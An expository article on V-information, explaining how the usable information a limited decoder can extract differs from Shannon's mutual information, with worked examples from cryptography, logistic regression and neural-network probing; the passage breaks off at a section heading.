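# Usable and available information: V-information and the comparison of what different decoders can extract

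## How can a message contain information that its reader cannot use?

Usable information is how much a message improves a particular reader's predictions. The idea belongs to information theory, the mathematical study of communication that the engineer Claude Shannon founded in 1948. Shannon's measure of what one thing reveals about another, mutual information, gives the available information, which is the amount a reader with unlimited computing power could extract. A reader, or decoder, may be a person, a simple rule or a machine-learning model, and real ones have limits. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) proposed V-information, a measure of what a given class of decoders can gain from a message. Researchers have since applied it to datasets, the internals of neural networks and messages that may carry hidden content.

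Available and usable information differ most in an encrypted message whose reader lacks the key. In a public-key cipher, which Diffie and Hellman (1976) proposed in *New Directions in Cryptography*, each user publishes one key for enciphering and keeps secret another for deciphering. Anyone can then send the user a message that only the user can easily read. Yet the ciphertext (the scrambled message) and the public key together determine the plaintext (the original), because if two plaintexts could produce the same ciphertext, the recipient could not tell which one the sender meant. An eavesdropper with unlimited time could therefore encrypt every possible plaintext with the public key until one produced the ciphertext. Diffie and Hellman concluded that no public-key system can withstand unlimited computation, and that its security depends entirely on how much computation the search takes.

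Extracting the information in a message can take an enormous amount of computation. In a scheme from "New Directions in Cryptography" (1976), a user picks a secret number X and publishes Y, the remainder when a fixed number raised to the power X is divided by a prime q. If q is 200 binary digits long, computing Y from X takes at most 400 multiplications. Y determines X exactly, but recovering X from Y took about 10<sup>30</sup> operations by the best method Diffie and Hellman knew. Faster algorithms now let ordinary computers recover X from a Y of that size published in 1976, although that Y contains no more information about X than it did then.

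"No practical reader" is thus an assumption about readers at a given date. On December 2, 2026, three US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, according to Matishak and Martin (2026, *Feds*), and experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, according to Geller (2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). If one of those systems is broken, old ciphertexts will become readable even though their digits have not changed.

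A reader with unlimited computing power gains nothing from the secret key, because the public key and the ciphertext already determine the plaintext. Other readers need the key to recover nearly anything from the message, so two readers of equal ability can get completely different information from it if only one has the key. Diffie and Hellman compared such secrets to the combination of a lock. Someone who knows the combination can open the lock in seconds, while a skilled locksmith needs hours, and someone who forgets it has no advantage over anyone else.

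With a one-time pad, by contrast, the sender combines the plaintext with a random key of the same length, which only the recipient shares, and never uses that key again. A reader without the key has no information available, because every plaintext of that length remains as likely as it was before the interception. Diffie and Hellman gave a small example of this kind of ambiguity. If someone replaces each letter of an English word with another letter and the result is XMD, the word could be "now", "and" or "the", and no computer can determine which. *Hiding Symbols and Functions* (2015) notes that perfect secrecy requires a random key with at least as much entropy as the message, which is why most systems rely instead on making the search require too much computation.

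### Information as a score in a prediction game

The exact definitions of entropy and mutual information are easiest to understand through a game. A forecaster must assign probabilities to the possible values of a target before learning which value occurred. The penalty, called log loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the value that occurred. It is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A forecaster who gave that value a probability of 1/2 loses one bit, and one who gave it 1/4 loses two. A forecaster who is certain of one value has zero loss if it occurs and infinite loss if it doesn't.

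On average, the forecaster loses least by stating the true probabilities. That lowest expected loss is the entropy of the target Y:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, derived the formula differently, from three requirements for a measure of uncertainty. It must vary continuously with the probabilities, rise with the number of equally likely outcomes, and add up correctly when a choice is split into stages. He proved that only this formula, apart from the choice of unit, meets all three.

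If the forecaster sees a message X before stating the probabilities, the lowest expected loss is the conditional entropy, H(Y|X). Mutual information is the difference that the message makes:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Suppose an observer at a harbour sends a one-digit report each evening, 1 for busy and 0 for quiet, and the target is whether a convoy sails the next day. The second and third columns below give the probability of each combination.

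| Report | Convoy sails | Convoy stays | Best forecast that it sails | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (busy) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| 0 (quiet) | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 bits |
| None seen | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0.811 bits |

Without the report, the best forecaster gives sailing a probability of 1/4. Its loss is then log₂ 4 = 2 bits on the quarter of days with a sailing and log₂ (4/3) = 0.415 bits on the three quarters spent in port. The average is 0.5 + 0.311 = 0.811 bits, which is H(Y). With the report, the loss is one bit on the busy half of the evenings and zero on the quiet half, so H(Y|X) is 0.5 bits and the report provides 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits of information about Y.

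A busy report raises the forecaster's uncertainty from 0.811 bits to 1 bit. Shannon proved that, averaged over all messages, knowing X never increases the uncertainty about Y, but a single message can increase it.

Suppose the observer now encrypts the digit with a public-key cipher. The simplest version of RSA would not hide it, because there are only two possible reports, and an eavesdropper could encrypt both 0 and 1 under the public key and see which result matched. Working systems mix fresh random digits into every encryption, so the same report looks different each evening, but each ciphertext still decrypts to only one report. The mutual information between ciphertext and convoy is therefore still 0.311 bits. But if the cipher is sound, a practical eavesdropper can do only negligibly better than repeating the forecast of 1/4, which has an average loss of 0.811 bits.

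With a one-time pad, the observer tosses a coin to choose a key digit and adds it to the report, counting 1 + 1 as 0. The digit sent is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the report. The chance of a sailing is 1/4 after either digit, the same as with no message, so the mutual information is zero. The mutual information is at its maximum for the other cipher, yet the practical eavesdropper scores the same against both.

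The contrast grows with longer messages. Many ciphers imitate the pad by stretching a short key into a long stream of digits that looks random, then adding that stream to the message. If the message is a million random bits and the key is 256 bits, someone who holds the ciphertext lacks only the key, so at most 256 bits of uncertainty about the message remain. The mutual information between ciphertext and message is therefore at least 999,744 bits, whereas with a true pad it would be zero. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes why such a cipher and a true pad look alike in practice. Without the key, no observer running in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length) can distinguish a strong generator's output from true randomness. Cryptographers conjecture that such generators exist, and much of their field depends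 on it.

### Why processing cannot add information

Encrypting the harbour report did not change its mutual information with the convoy, and decrypting it would not either. Both follow from a general rule, the data processing inequality. For any function t that someone might apply to a message,

I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

Applying a computation t to a message X cannot add mutual information about a target. We can prove this with the prediction game. A forecaster who holds X and has unlimited computing power can compute t(X) and make the same forecast as someone who holds t(X), so the best score with X is at least as good as the best score with t(X). If t is reversible, a forecaster who holds t(X) can also recover X, so the two best scores are equal.

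This rule is valuable to communications engineers. In Shannon's model of communication, a source sends a message through a transmitter and a noisy channel to a receiver. Shannon set aside the meaning of messages as irrelevant to the engineering problem. Engineers care about how much of the original message gets through. The inequality guarantees that no equipment at the receiving end can restore what the noise destroyed, which gives engineers a limit against which to judge any design.

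An image classifier computes features such as edges and shapes from raw pixels, then predicts a label from those features. By the data processing inequality, the features can't have more mutual information with the label than the pixels had. But Xu and colleagues point out that the purpose of learning features is to make the label easier to predict. Mutual information doesn't measure this improvement. Even excellent features would have no more mutual information with the label than pixels that had been reversibly scrambled to look like noise.

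Finzi and colleagues find the same difficulty in data that computers generate. Read naively, the inequality implies that synthetic training data is worthless, because it is computed from what was already there. Their strongest example is AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play using only the rules and its own practice, with no human games. The rules are short and deterministic, so by Shannon's measure there was almost nothing to learn. In a sense this is right, because a reader with unlimited computing power could deduce perfect play from the rules alone, but that doesn't help anyone who has to find good moves with a real computer.

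### Where the reader drops out

Shannon's entropy and conditional entropy are the lowest losses that any forecaster could achieve, including forecasters that no computer could ever run. Taking the minimum over all forecasters leaves only probabilities in the formula, with no term for the person or machine doing the reading. Diffie and Hellman described Shannon's theory in these terms, as the study of the best performance obtainable with unlimited computation.

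Shannon used real readers, but only as evidence about ideal ones. One way he estimated the redundancy of English, the share of a text that the structure of the language determines, was to delete letters and ask someone to restore them. If a person can restore a text with half its letters missing, the redundancy must be more than half. He would have learned little from a failure, since a better reader might have succeeded.

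An appendix to *Why Finite Intelligence Works in an Infinite World* (2026) gives an example in which two messages carry the same amount of information about a string, but a reader with limited computing time can use only one of them to answer a question about it. Let X be a string of n random binary digits, and let f be a one-way permutation, which is a rule that gives each string its own output of the same length and is easy to compute but hard to reverse. One reader receives X and another receives f(X). Both messages have n bits of mutual information with X, the most possible. Each reader is then given a random selection of the n positions and asked whether the digits of X in those positions add up to an odd or an even number. The reader with X can answer in a number of steps proportional to n. The reader with f(X), if confined to polynomial time, can do at most negligibly better than a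 coin toss. This follows from a theorem of Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin, which shows that predicting this one answer from f(X) is as hard as recovering all of X. The result assumes that one-way permutations exist, and it holds in the limit of long strings.

Most cases outside cryptography are milder. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, consider a language model that learns to judge whether a sentence expresses a positive or a negative opinion. Encrypting the sentence leaves its mutual information with the answer unchanged but makes the task much harder. Translating it into a language with very complex grammar also makes the task harder for the same model, though presumably by less than encryption does. Usability therefore comes in degrees, and labeling a sentence, an image or a neural network's internal state only "readable"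 or "unreadable" would leave out how hard its information is to use.

To allow for such degrees, Xu and colleagues keep the prediction game and its log loss but replace the best forecaster imaginable with the best one in a set that the investigator chooses beforehand. If the set is unrestricted, the result is again Shannon's mutual information. With a narrower set, the encrypted harbour report can score zero and the plain one 0.311 bits, as an eavesdropper would expect. The next step is to specify which sets of forecasters can represent a reader and how to measure information for that reader.

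## How is V-information defined?

Xu and colleagues call the chosen set of forecasters, V, a predictive family. It might contain every linear model, or every neural network with a particular design. V-information is the lowest expected log loss that its members can reach without the message, minus the lowest they can reach with it.

### Which sets of decoders qualify

Each member f of a predictive family takes either a message x or a null input ∅, which means that no message came, and gives a probability for every possible value of the target. The probability that f gives to the value y is written f(y|x) after message x and f(y|∅) with no message. In the harbour example, a report of 0 means that the harbour is quiet, while ∅ means that no report came that evening. For most language tasks, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend an empty string as the null input.

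The set must also satisfy a condition called optional ignorance:

If some f in V can make a forecast P, then V also contains an f′ that always forecasts P, with or without a message: f′(·|x) = f′(·|∅) = P for every message x.

If a member of V makes a forecast in one situation, V must also have a member that makes the same forecast for every message and when there is no message.

Suppose a forecaster at the harbour gives sailing a probability of 1/2 after a busy report, 0 after a quiet one and 1/4 when no report comes. A predictive family that includes this forecaster must also include three others who ignore reports and always forecast 1/2, 0 and 1/4 respectively. A family of just these four satisfies the condition. Xu and colleagues note that many machine-learning models also satisfy it, often because setting some weights to zero makes a model ignore its input.

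### From V-entropy to V-information

The V-entropy of a target Y is the lowest expected log loss that V can reach with no message:

H<sub>V</sub>(Y) = inf<sub>f∈V</sub> E[−log₂ f(Y|∅)]

The conditional V-entropy is the lowest expected log loss that V can reach with the message X:

H<sub>V</sub>(Y|X) = inf<sub>f∈V</sub> E[−log₂ f(Y|X)]

Here E is the average under the true probabilities. The abbreviation inf stands for infimum, which is like a minimum except that the members of V may only approach it without ever reaching it. V-information is the difference between the two entropies:

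I<sub>V</sub>(X→Y) = H<sub>V</sub>(Y) − H<sub>V</sub>(Y|X)

The arrow points from the message to the target, because swapping them can change the value.

Without a report, the best forecast among the four harbour forecasters is 1/4, with a loss of 0.811 bits. Always forecasting 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit, and always forecasting 0 has an infinite expected loss because the convoy sometimes sails. With the report, the forecaster who uses it has the lowest loss, 0.5 bits. The V-information is therefore 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits. This equals the mutual information, even though V has only four members, because one of them gives the true probabilities in every situation. Without that member, the V-information would be zero.

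V-information measures what the best decoder in the family V can extract, and that need not be the decoder an observer uses. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (Wu, 2026) compares two systems with the same internal state, which fully determines a binary target. One system always answers correctly and the other is wrong half the time. If V contains a decoder that reads the state correctly, the V-information is one bit for both systems. To represent the second system's limits, an investigator must choose a narrower V and state that assumption.

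The subtraction also requires finite losses. Suppose the only member of V always assigns probability 1 to a fair coin landing heads. Its expected loss is infinite with or without a message, so V-information is undefined.

### A worked example with two bits

Let X consist of two independent fair bits, X₁ and X₂, and let Y be 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Both values of Y are equally likely, so H(Y) is 1 bit. X determines Y, so H(Y|X) is zero and the mutual information is 1 bit.

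Now let V be logistic regression, a standard model that computes a score s from weighted inputs and converts it into a probability:

s = b + w₁X₁ + w₂X₂

f(1|X) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−s</sup>)

With no message, the model uses a separate constant score, c. If w₁ and w₂ are zero and c equals b, the model ignores the bits, so V satisfies optional ignorance. The best forecast without the bits is 1/2, which gives a V-entropy of 1 bit.

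With the bits, the four equally likely cases have these scores and losses:

| X₁ | X₂ | Y | Score | Log loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | b | log₂(1 + e<sup>b</sup>) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | b + w₂ | log₂(1 + e<sup>−(b + w₂)</sup>) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | b + w₁ | log₂(1 + e<sup>−(b + w₁)</sup>) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | b + w₁ + w₂ | log₂(1 + e<sup>b + w₁ + w₂</sup>) |

A good model would give low scores when the bits match and high scores when they differ. But the two scores for matching bits have the same sum as the two scores for differing bits, 2b + w₁ + w₂, so no choice of weights can make one sum lower than the other.

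The best forecast is always 1/2, as the losses in the table show. Each loss has the form log₂(1 + e<sup>t</sup>), and the four values of t add up to zero. Because this function curves upwards, its average over the four cases is at least its value at the average t, which is log₂(1 + e<sup>0</sup>) = 1 bit. The average loss is exactly 1 bit only if every t is zero, which means the forecast is always 1/2. The conditional V-entropy is therefore 1 bit and the V-information is zero.

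The computer scientists Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert first observed that no linear classifier can separate these four cases, and *Comparing Classical and Quantum Variational Classifiers on the XOR Problem* (2026) proves this by contradiction. A linear classifier can still get three of the four right. For instance, logistic regression with the score −1 + 2X₁ + 2X₂ favours the wrong answer only when both bits are 1. Its loss is 4.40 bits in that case and 0.45 bits in each of the others. The average is 1.44 bits, which is worse than the 1 bit lost by always forecasting 1/2. The V-information of zero thus depends on using log loss. A version of the measure based on accuracy would show an improvement from 50% to 75%.

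If we add the product X₁X₂ as a third input with weight w₃, we can set b = −k, w₁ = w₂ = 2k and w₃ = −4k for any positive number k. The score is then −k when the bits match and k when they differ, so the loss is log₂(1 + e<sup>−k</sup>) in all four cases. At k = 5 this is about 0.01 bits. The loss approaches zero as k grows but never reaches it, which is why the definition uses an infimum. The conditional V-entropy is therefore zero, and the V-information is 1 bit.

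The product adds no mutual information, since anyone with the two bits can compute it, but it makes their information usable by logistic regression. Keeping the message as two bits and expanding V to include models that multiply them has the same effect.

### Why decoders must be free to ignore the message

Suppose the harbour forecaster receives the result of a coin toss unrelated to the convoy, which should provide no information. If V contains only one forecaster, who gives sailing its true probability of 1/4 when there is no message and 1/2 after any message, the loss rises from 0.811 bits to 1 bit and the V-information is −0.189 bits. If the forecaster instead gives 1/2 when there is no message and 1/4 after any message, the V-information is +0.189 bits, even though the toss reveals nothing about the convoy.

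Optional ignorance prevents both errors. It requires V to include a forecaster that always predicts 1/4, so the lowest loss is 0.811 bits with or without knowledge of the toss, and the V-information is zero.

Xu and colleagues showed more generally that if a member can make a forecast without a message but no single member makes it after every message, then some combination of message and target has negative V-information. They also showed that if members can make a forecast only after a message, then some message has positive V-information about a target that is independent of it. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) call optional ignorance crucial for interpreting V-information as the benefit of a message.

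Some neural networks violate the condition. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes a network whose first layer mixes two inputs with fixed random weights. The later layers receive only the mixture, so the network cannot ignore either input. If training can change the first layer, it can give the unwanted input zero weight. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore say that most neural models meet the condition if fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) leaves no parameters frozen.

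### Families that give familiar quantities

If V contains all possible predictors, V-information is mutual information. To prove this, consider one message x, after which the true probabilities of the target are P(y|x). The expected loss of a predictor f has two parts:

E[−log₂ f(Y|x)] = H(Y|x) + KL(P(·|x) ‖ f(·|x))

The first part, H(Y|x), is the entropy of Y that remains after the message x. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log₂(P(y|x)/f(y|x)) under the true probabilities. It measures the extra loss from forecasting f when the truth is P, and it is never negative and is zero only when the forecast matches the truth. If all predictors are available, one of them gives the true probabilities after every message, so the conditional V-entropy equals Shannon's H(Y|X). By the same argument, the V-entropy without a message equals H(Y), and the difference between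 the two is the mutual information. *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (2020) attributes this result to the strict properness of log loss, meaning that only the true probabilities minimise it.

In a smaller family, some extra loss may remain. A lemma in *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026) gives its size:

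H<sub>V</sub>(Y|X) − H(Y|X) = inf<sub>f∈V</sub> E[KL(P(·|X) ‖ f(·|X))]

For logistic regression on the two bits, this gap is 1 bit, because the true probabilities are always 0 or 1 and the best forecast the model can make is 1/2.

V-information therefore equals mutual information plus the family's extra loss without the message, minus its extra loss with the message. If V can output the target's overall probabilities, it has no extra loss without the message, so V-information can't exceed mutual information. V-information can be larger if V can't output those probabilities. For example, suppose a harbour forecaster can only use probabilities of 0, 1/2 and 1, and the message reveals whether the convoy will sail. The message reduces the loss from 1 bit to zero, so V-information is 1 bit, while mutual information is 0.811 bits. *Measuring Information in Text Explanations* (2023) notes that V-information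 is in general neither a lower nor an upper bound on mutual information.

Some families turn V-entropy into a familiar measure of spread. Suppose the target is a number, and each member of V forecasts a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with its own mean μ but a fixed variance of 1/2. For a continuous target, log loss uses the probability density instead of a probability. With natural logarithms, which measure information in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), the loss is

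(y − μ)² + ½ ln π

The average loss is lowest when μ is the true mean of Y, so the V-entropy is Var(Y), the variance of Y, plus a constant of about 0.57. If the forecast density is instead proportional to e<sup>−|y − μ|</sup>, the V-entropy is the mean absolute deviation plus a constant. Xu and colleagues measure that deviation from the mean, but the median minimises the average loss, so their formula holds only when the mean minimises it too.

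If the predictive family allows Gaussians with any mean and variance, the V-entropy becomes ½ ln(2πe Var(Y)). This is the highest Shannon entropy possible for a target with the same mean and variance as Y. Xu and colleagues proved a similar result for exponential families, a broad class of distributions that includes the Gaussians.

With linear predictors, V-information becomes the variance that a regression explains. Without a message, each member again forecasts a Gaussian with variance 1/2 and any mean. With a message X, the mean is a linear function a + bX. The two entropies are

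H<sub>V</sub>(Y) = Var(Y) + ½ ln π

H<sub>V</sub>(Y|X) = min<sub>a,b</sub> E[(Y − a − bX)²] + ½ ln π

The constants cancel in the subtraction. R², the coefficient of determination, is the share of the variance that the best linear regression explains, or 1 − min E[(Y − a − bX)²]/Var(Y). Therefore

I<sub>V</sub>(X→Y) = Var(Y) − min<sub>a,b</sub> E[(Y − a − bX)²] = R² × Var(Y)

The constant a is necessary for optional ignorance. Without it, a predictor that ignored X could forecast only a mean of zero.

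For example, let X have a variance of 1, and let Y be 2X plus independent noise with a variance of 4. The variance of Y is 8 and the regression leaves 4 unexplained, so R² is 0.5 and the V-information is 4 nats. If X and the noise are Gaussian, the mutual information is only ½ ln 2, or 0.35 nats. V-information is much larger because a forecast variance of 1/2 is far too small for this target. The forecasts are overconfident with or without X, but using X greatly reduces the penalty for overconfidence.

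This form of V-information also depends on the units of Y. Doubling every value of Y quadruples its variance and raises the V-information from 4 nats to 16, while the mutual information stays the same. R² does not depend on units. *When Does Text Inform?* (2026), which tests measures of how much text helps to forecast a time series, uses R² as the V-information and omits the variance.

### What a message adds to existing information

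Decoders often have some information before a message arrives. Conditional V-information measures what a new message Z adds for family V when the decoder already has X:

I<sub>V</sub>(Z→Y|X) = H<sub>V</sub>(Y|X) − H<sub>V</sub>(Y|X,Z)

In the version that Anwar and colleagues use, the decoder always receives X, and only Z can be null.

Suppose a decoder has the first of the two fair bits, X₁, then receives X₂. The target Y is again 1 when they differ.

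| Family | Lowest loss with X₁ | Lowest loss with both bits | What X₂ adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Logistic regression with the product X₁X₂ | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Neither bit alone has any mutual information with Y, but together they determine it. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) calls this the canonical example of synergy. X₂ gives a full bit of information about Y to a decoder that already has X₁ and can combine the two.

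The difference between two messages' V-information does not measure what one adds to the other. Suppose a convoy is equally likely to head north or south and, independently, to leave by day or by night, and the target is the combination of direction and time. A report of the direction provides 1 bit, and so does a report of the time, so the difference is zero. Yet the report of the time adds 1 bit for a decoder that already has the direction, provided V can use both reports.

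Hewitt and colleagues extended the definition to any number of variables. A separate null input for each variable becomes unwieldy, because any subset could be missing and each subset would need its own optional-ignorance condition. They instead divide the variables X₁, …, X<sub>n</sub> into a known set C and an unknown set. The decoder receives the true values of the known variables and a fixed constant, such as zero, in place of each unknown one. For a further variable X<sub>j</sub>, the definition is

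I<sub>V</sub>(X<sub>j</sub>→Y|C) = H<sub>V</sub>(Y|C) − H<sub>V</sub>(Y|C ∪ {X<sub>j</sub>})

If C is empty, this is ordinary V-information. Optional ignorance now requires that, for any member of V and any fixed values of the unknown variables, another member makes the forecasts the first makes at those fixed values, whatever values the unknown variables actually take. The choice of constant therefore does not affect the result.

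With a single message, this definition is equivalent to the one with a null input. To convert a family of the original kind, Hewitt and colleagues replace each member with two decoders. One makes the member's forecasts for actual messages, and the other always makes the member's forecast for no message. The lowest losses with and without the message stay the same, so the V-information does too.

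## Which rules of Shannon information still hold?

The rules of Shannon information that assume only that a decoder can ignore a message still hold for V-information, but those that assume the decoder can perform any computation do not.

### Rules that survive

A message never has negative V-information. Take any member of V and the forecast P that it makes without a message. By optional ignorance, V also has a member that forecasts P after every message, with the same expected loss. Any loss that V can reach without the message is therefore also within its reach with the message:

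H<sub>V</sub>(Y|X) ≤ H<sub>V</sub>(Y), so I<sub>V</sub>(X→Y) ≥ 0

A message that is independent of the target has zero V-information. Suppose a member of V forecasts P after receiving the message x. Because the target is independent of the message, P has the same expected loss with or without it. By optional ignorance, some member of V forecasts P without a message, so this loss can't be lower than H<sub>V</sub>(Y). This holds for every message, so H<sub>V</sub>(Y|X) is at least H<sub>V</sub>(Y). We have just seen that it is also at most H<sub>V</sub>(Y), so the two are equal.

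The converse is false. For logistic regression, the two fair bits have zero V-information about whether they differ, although they determine the answer.

V-entropy never rises when the family of predictors grows. If a family U contains every member of V, the lowest loss in U is at most the lowest loss in V, with or without a message. Shannon entropy is the V-entropy of the set of all predictors, which contains every family, so V-entropy is never lower than Shannon entropy.

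Xu and colleagues proved these three rules for a single message, and Hewitt and colleagues extended them to several variables. The extended rule on independence requires the new variable to be independent of the target and the known variables taken together. Independence from each separately is not enough, as the example of the two fair bits showed.

The definition for several variables also preserves a chain rule, because the middle terms cancel when we add up the gains from successive messages:

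I<sub>V</sub>(X₁→Y) + I<sub>V</sub>(X₂→Y|X₁) = H<sub>V</sub>(Y) − H<sub>V</sub>(Y|X₁,X₂)

The total information is the same whichever message comes first, but each message's share may depend on the order. With the two fair bits and a family that can multiply them, the first bit to arrive adds no information and the second adds 1 bit.

### How computation creates usable information

The data processing inequality fails if we replace mutual information with V-information. Xu and colleagues give the example of a decryption algorithm t applied to a ciphertext X, where V is a class of language-processing functions and Y is some label of the text. The ciphertext has almost no V-information about the label, but the decrypted text has some:

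I<sub>V</sub>(t(X)→Y) > I<sub>V</sub>(X→Y) ≈ 0

Feature learning creates usable information in the same way decryption does. Hewitt and colleagues compare two ways to represent a sentence. One assigns each sentence a unique whole number, and the other uses the internal state of BERT, a neural network trained on large amounts of text. Both have the same mutual information with any property of the sentence, as long as no two sentences share a representation. But a simple model can predict far more from BERT's state, because BERT has already done much of the necessary computation.

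Xu and colleagues tested a case in which V-information changed along a sequence while mutual information stayed constant. They made short videos of two handwritten digits that moved according to fixed rules, with no randomness. By their account, every pair of frames had the same mutual information. They estimated V-information using a type of neural network that predicts images pixel by pixel as V. An algorithm could use these estimates to recover the order of frames fewer than nine steps apart. The estimates became more irregular at longer distances, which the researchers attributed to overfitting, where the network learns accidental details of its training examples.

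Researchers describe this failure differently. Xu and colleagues write that V-information violates the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says that a useful feature does not violate it, because the feature only makes existing information more usable. Both are right about the mathematics, because the inequality is a theorem about mutual information and remains true, while the corresponding statement about V-information is false.

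### When the data processing inequality returns

Processing cannot create usable information for a family that could do the same processing itself. Suppose that for every member f of V, another member g makes the forecast from x that f makes from t(x):

g(·|x) = f(·|t(x)) for every message x

A decoder that receives X can then use g to match the loss that f reaches with t(X). The lowest loss with X is therefore no higher than the lowest loss with t(X). The V-entropy without a message is the same in both cases, so

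I<sub>V</sub>(t(X)→Y) ≤ I<sub>V</sub>(X→Y)

For logistic regression, this covers every transformation that only multiplies inputs by constants and adds them together. If we replace the two fair bits with their sum and difference, the score becomes

b + w₁(X₁ + X₂) + w₂(X₁ − X₂) = b + (w₁ + w₂)X₁ + (w₁ − w₂)X₂

This is another logistic regression on the original bits, so the V-information remains zero. Supplying the product X₁X₂ could raise the V-information to 1 bit because logistic regression cannot compute that product.

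Neural networks with a fixed number of layers generally lack this protection. If someone processes the data with a two-layer network and passes the result to a three-layer one, a single network may need five layers to match the combination. Learned features can therefore help a small network even when a larger one could compute them itself.

Polynomial-time processing of a message cannot increase the information that the family of all polynomial-time decoders can extract from it, since the processing and decoding together still take polynomial time. Processing can increase what a family with a fixed time limit can extract, such as one second on a particular computer, because a decoder that needs the whole second to make its forecast has no time left to process the message first.

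Decryption with a secret key also takes polynomial time, but it is not an exception when the sender always uses the same key. For every possible key, the family of all polynomial-time decoders includes one with that key built in. The best decoder in the family is then the one that contains the sender's key, so the ciphertext has as much V-information as the plaintext. V-entropy depends only on the lowest loss in the family, however hard it would be to find the decoder that reaches it.

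To represent an eavesdropper who lacks the key, an investigator could generate a new pair of keys for each message and include the public key in the message. A decoder with one secret key built in could then read at most a tiny share of the messages. To read the rest, it would have to break the cipher, which is impossible in polynomial time if the cipher is secure. Someone with the secret keys could still create usable information by decrypting the messages, because no decoder in the family could do this itself.

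### Why direction matters

Mutual information is the same in both directions. The uncertainty about a pair of variables is H(X) + H(Y|X) if we learn X first and H(Y) + H(X|Y) if we learn Y first. These sums are equal, so H(Y) − H(Y|X) = H(X) − H(X|Y). V-entropies need not obey this equation, because predicting Y from X may take a different computation from predicting X from Y.

One-way functions are the clearest example of asymmetry in V-information. Let X be a string of n random binary digits, f a one-way permutation and V the family of polynomial-time predictors. A predictor that receives X can compute f(X) exactly, which reduces its loss from n bits to zero, so the V-information from X to f(X) is n bits. No polynomial-time predictor can reliably recover X from f(X), although the mutual information is n bits in both directions.

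Xu and colleagues conclude that V-information is much greater in the easy direction, but the size of the difference depends on the function. Suppose f leaves the first half of an n-bit string unchanged and applies a one-way permutation to the second half. Recovering the whole string is still infeasible, so f is one-way. But anyone can read the first half from the output, so the V-information in the hard direction is at least n/2 bits.

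Asymmetry can also come from units alone. In the earlier regression example, the V-information is 4 nats from X to Y but 0.5 nats from Y to X. The values differ because the target's variance is 8 when predicting Y and 1 when predicting X, while R² is 0.5 in both directions.

Xu and colleagues note that several methods for discovering causes assume that an effect is usually easier to predict from its cause than a cause from its effect. They used V-information to find which genes regulate which others in a simulated dataset of 20 genes with 660 data points. It was more accurate than four standard estimators of mutual information. They considered it better suited to the task because regulation has a direction. The comparison doesn't isolate that advantage, though, because the methods also differed in how they estimated information from data. The predictors also had a fixed variance of 1/2, so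 differences in scale between genes could have contributed to the difference in V-information between the two directions.

### When V-information exceeds mutual information

V-information can be far greater than mutual information if the family makes very poor forecasts without the message. Let the message X be a fair bit, 0 or 1, and let the target Y be 20X plus Gaussian noise with variance 1/2, so that Y clusters around 0 and 20. Let V again be the linear Gaussian predictors with variance 1/2.

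Without the message, the best mean to forecast is 10, halfway between the clusters. The expected squared error is 100 from the distance to either cluster plus 0.5 from the noise. With the message, the best mean is 20X and only the noise remains. The expected losses in nats are

H<sub>V</sub>(Y) = 100.5 + ½ ln π

H<sub>V</sub>(Y|X) = 0.5 + ½ ln π

The V-information is therefore 100 nats, although the mutual information can't exceed the entropy of B, which is 1 bit, or 0.69 nats. Nearly all the V-information comes from correcting a bad forecast. Without the message, the predictors must use a single narrow bell curve, which does best when centered around 10, where Y almost never falls.

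Enlarging the family reduces the V-information in this example. If the predictors' variance can also be adjusted, a wide bell curve can cover both clusters when there is no message, and the V-information falls to ½ ln 201, or 2.65 nats. If the family includes all possible predictors, one of them can forecast the two clusters exactly, and the V-information equals the mutual information of about 0.69 nats.

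V-information can't exceed mutual information if V can forecast the target's true overall probabilities, because the target's V-entropy without a message is then H(Y). Ordinary classifiers with an intercept meet this condition because, when every weight is zero, the intercepts can produce any fixed set of probabilities. *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* assumes that a family can make any constant forecast, and notes that this is typically true of classifiers but not of regression models in general.

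Some researchers state the upper limit without this condition. For example, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues write in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) that V-information is a lower bound on mutual information. This is true in their case because they trained a linear classifier with an intercept to tell from BERT's internal state whether a word was singular or plural. It would be false for the Gaussian predictors above.

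When the condition holds, there is also a limit on how much usable information computation can create. The processed message t(X) can't have more V-information than mutual information, and by Shannon's inequality it can't have more mutual information than X:

I<sub>V</sub>(t(X)→Y) ≤ I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

Decrypting the harbour report, for instance, can raise its V-information from almost zero to 0.311 bits, but no further processing can raise it higher.

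The right feature can bring even a simple family up to this limit. Suppose Y is 0 or 1, neither value is ever certain, and the feature is

t(x) = ln(P(1|x)/P(0|x))

Logistic regression with a weight of 1 and an intercept of zero turns this feature back into the true probability P(1|x), so the feature's V-information about Y equals the mutual information between X and Y. Computing the feature is the difficult part. *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* similarly shows that when the input determines the label, an unrestricted encoder can produce a representation from which even a limited classifier predicts the label perfectly.

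### Why a more capable decoder may gain less

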